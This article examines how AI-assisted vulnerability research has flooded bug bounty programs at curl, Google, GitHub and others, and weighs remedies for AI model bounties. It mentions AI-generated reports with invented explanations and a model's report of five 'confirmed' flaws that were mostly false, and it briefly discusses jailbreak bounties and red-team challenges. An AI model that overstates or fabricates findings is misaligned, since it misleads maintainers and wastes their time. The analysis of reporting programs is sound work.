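At the end of March, HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking new reports. Software companies had funded the program since 2012 to reward people who found flaws in open-source software. It had awarded more than $1.5 million, 80% for discoveries and 20% for repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne attributed the pause less to false reports than to AI helping people find flaws faster,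 which it said had upset the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them.

The pause also cut off funding for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Node.js still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, InfoWorld reported. Nextcloud, a maker of file-sharing software, suspended its own payments because of false AI-written reports. It now considers only reports that people have checked by hand and can support with screenshots, according to Heise's *Due to AI*.

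Google's open-source bounty was working reasonably well in 2025, when 62 of 192 reports earned a reward. By March 2026, Google was seeing a surge of AI-generated reports, some with invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding errors, but in parts of a program that never run, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). Google first responded by demanding stronger proof for some reports and ending payment for some less serious flaws. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google would no longer accept AI-generated reports at all, but the statement it quoted only asked for better evidence.

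The stricter rules weren't enough, and on October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It plans to redesign this part of the program and give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Poireault notes that reports already submitted are unaffected and that people can still report supply-chain problems, such as a way to slip hostile code into a Google project.

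Google raised its top Android payment to $1.5 million, for an attack on a Pixel phone's security chip that needs no action by the victim, and cut the basic rewards for common Chrome bugs, according to CyberMaterial. It also asked for short, reproducible evidence instead of long write-ups. An attack that breaks all the way out of Chrome can still earn up to $250,000, and Google expects its total payments to rise in 2026, Kovacs reported. The company is therefore moving money toward work that is still difficult for AI models.

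GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty in two, effective July 27, 2026. Anyone can still report to the public program, but established researchers can join an invitation-only "VIP" program with much higher rewards.

| Severity | Public program | VIP program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

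GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more. GitHub (2026) said it made the change because its queue was growing, and that it wanted fewer low-effort and AI-generated reports.

### When the reports are good

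False reports to curl had practically disappeared by spring 2026, but the team's workload grew. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all were written with AI, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. Developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

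Stenberg mainly credits better tools, rather than the end of payments, for the drop in false reports to curl, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Google's experience seems to suggest that payment matters, since it was still offering up to $31,337 for an open-source flaw when it complained in October that most automated submissions were invalid. But the two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because even in curl's much-improved queue, about 85% of reports don't describe a vulnerability. Many of them identify an ordinary bug, which curl's developers are glad to fix but a bounty program would reject.

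Good reports take more work to handle than bad ones. For each real vulnerability, Stenberg has to verify the claim, write a fix, find when the bug entered the code and draft a public advisory. By the time Stenberg wrote *ignore the slop* and related posts, curl was receiving more than one report a day and had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Stenberg was working more than ever and worried about the team's health. None of the vulnerabilities found in the last few years was rated above medium severity.

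The models still make mistakes. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl's code and sent the team a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. Scans with other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in less than a year, so there was less left to find.

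That history suggests the flood of reports may come partly from a backlog of old bugs. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, commented on Stenberg's post that some of the reported bugs were more than ten years old. He expected fewer reports once developers had dealt with those old bugs. Stenberg is less sure, because developers keep adding new code and new mistakes.

Companies with their own models can use them to look for flaws before outsiders do. Keverenge reports that Google's PageBreak agent has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's web applications, and that other agents prevent hundreds of vulnerabilities a month in its infrastructure code. OpenAI's engineers use the company's models to find vulnerabilities, reproduce them and test fixes, according to Pogorelec. OpenAI also paid outside firms to look for jailbreaks before it released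 GPT-5.6.

Internal searches should leave outsiders with fewer easy finds and make the remaining ones more valuable, which may be one reason for OpenAI's higher rewards. But these searches don't solve the repair problem. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, say that discoveries by AI models inside and outside Google have left the company "completely overwhelmed" and affected how it delivers Android fixes. GrapheneOS is outside Google and depends on those fixes, but its account matches what HackerOne said about open-source software.

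### Have AI bounties been affected?

The programs in these examples that closed or cut rewards all cover conventional software. Google still pays for AI flaws, and it directs reports about open-source code closely tied to its AI products to its AI program. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, which suggests that false reports were not overwhelming it.

The evidence that AI bounty programs are under strain is indirect. Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's public bounties, had the sharp increase in March, but its figure covers all its customers. Microsoft saw a large AI-driven rise in reports in the first half of 2026, but gave no separate number for Copilot. An AI bounty program could be in serious trouble without outsiders knowing, because companies rarely publish how many invalid reports they receive.

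AI products may attract fewer AI-written reports than curl because their flaws are harder to search for automatically. Anyone can download curl's code and have a model search it overnight, but to find a flaw in a hosted chatbot, a researcher has to attack the live service, where the company can limit requests and close accounts. Jailbreaks, however, are very easy to mass-produce, as the DEF CON organizers learned when they offered $50 for each one. Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their bounties avoid these reports. If they began to pay for single bad answers, they would probably get far more reports than curl ever did.

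### Proof, reputation and invitations

The simplest remedy is to require a working demonstration. According to daily.dev, GitHub introduced this rule before it restructured its bounty, and it welcomes findings made with AI as long as a person has checked them. A newcomer with a real finding can meet the requirement as easily as a veteran. But the requirement won't reduce the number of valid reports, because producing a demonstration is now "just a prompt or two", as Stenberg put it.

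A demonstration also proves less when a report concerns model behavior, because the output varies and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. Screenshots like those Nextcloud asks for would be very weak evidence, since anyone can edit one or repeat a question until the model gives a bad answer. A complete record of every attempt, like the one the DEF CON system kept, would be much better.

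Reputation rules are harder on newcomers. GitHub's public program now uses HackerOne's "signal", a score based on how a researcher's earlier reports turned out. Someone below the threshold gets up to four initial submissions to establish a record. If a person forwards whatever a model produces and is right 1% of the time, they have only about a 4% chance of a valid report in four attempts. A researcher who is right half the time has a 94% chance. For someone with the 15% success rate of curl's reporters before 2025, the chance is

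1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48

or about 48%. The limit would therefore stop most of the spam, along with about half of the people who are no worse than curl's typical reporter used to be.

GitHub's VIP program is fairly easy to enter, since one critical finding is enough, or two high, four medium or seven low. But programs like this depend on severity ratings, and Microsoft, for example, doesn't give harmful content a rating. Under such a policy, a specialist in self-harm could never qualify, however well they documented a chatbot's failures. The people best placed to notice bad behavior, such as teachers and nurses, are also unlikely to have a record on a hacking platform.

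Private programs reduce the volume further, and AI companies already use them for jailbreaks. Google values invited work highly, paying about $5,700 per report at the Tokyo event compared with about $370 in the first year of its AI bounties, though some of the difference must come from the choice of targets and the event's prices. But a program limited to known experts would probably not have invited the lawyer who became the most successful contestant on Gray Swan's original platform.

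Reporting programs could stay open to anyone if software checked submissions first. Curl already does this for proposed code changes, which must pass about 200 automated checks before a person needs to look at them. Stenberg says false submissions are much less of a problem there. Checking vulnerability reports is harder to automate because, in his experience, models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity.

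Automated checking of reports about model behavior works best when the company has written the test beforehand. Anthropic's grader for its public jailbreak challenge worked this way, but it would not have helped assess a kind of harm that the test didn't cover. When a report describes unfamiliar behavior, a company could still automatically rerun the prompts and measure how often the behavior occurs, leaving its staff to judge whether it is harmful.
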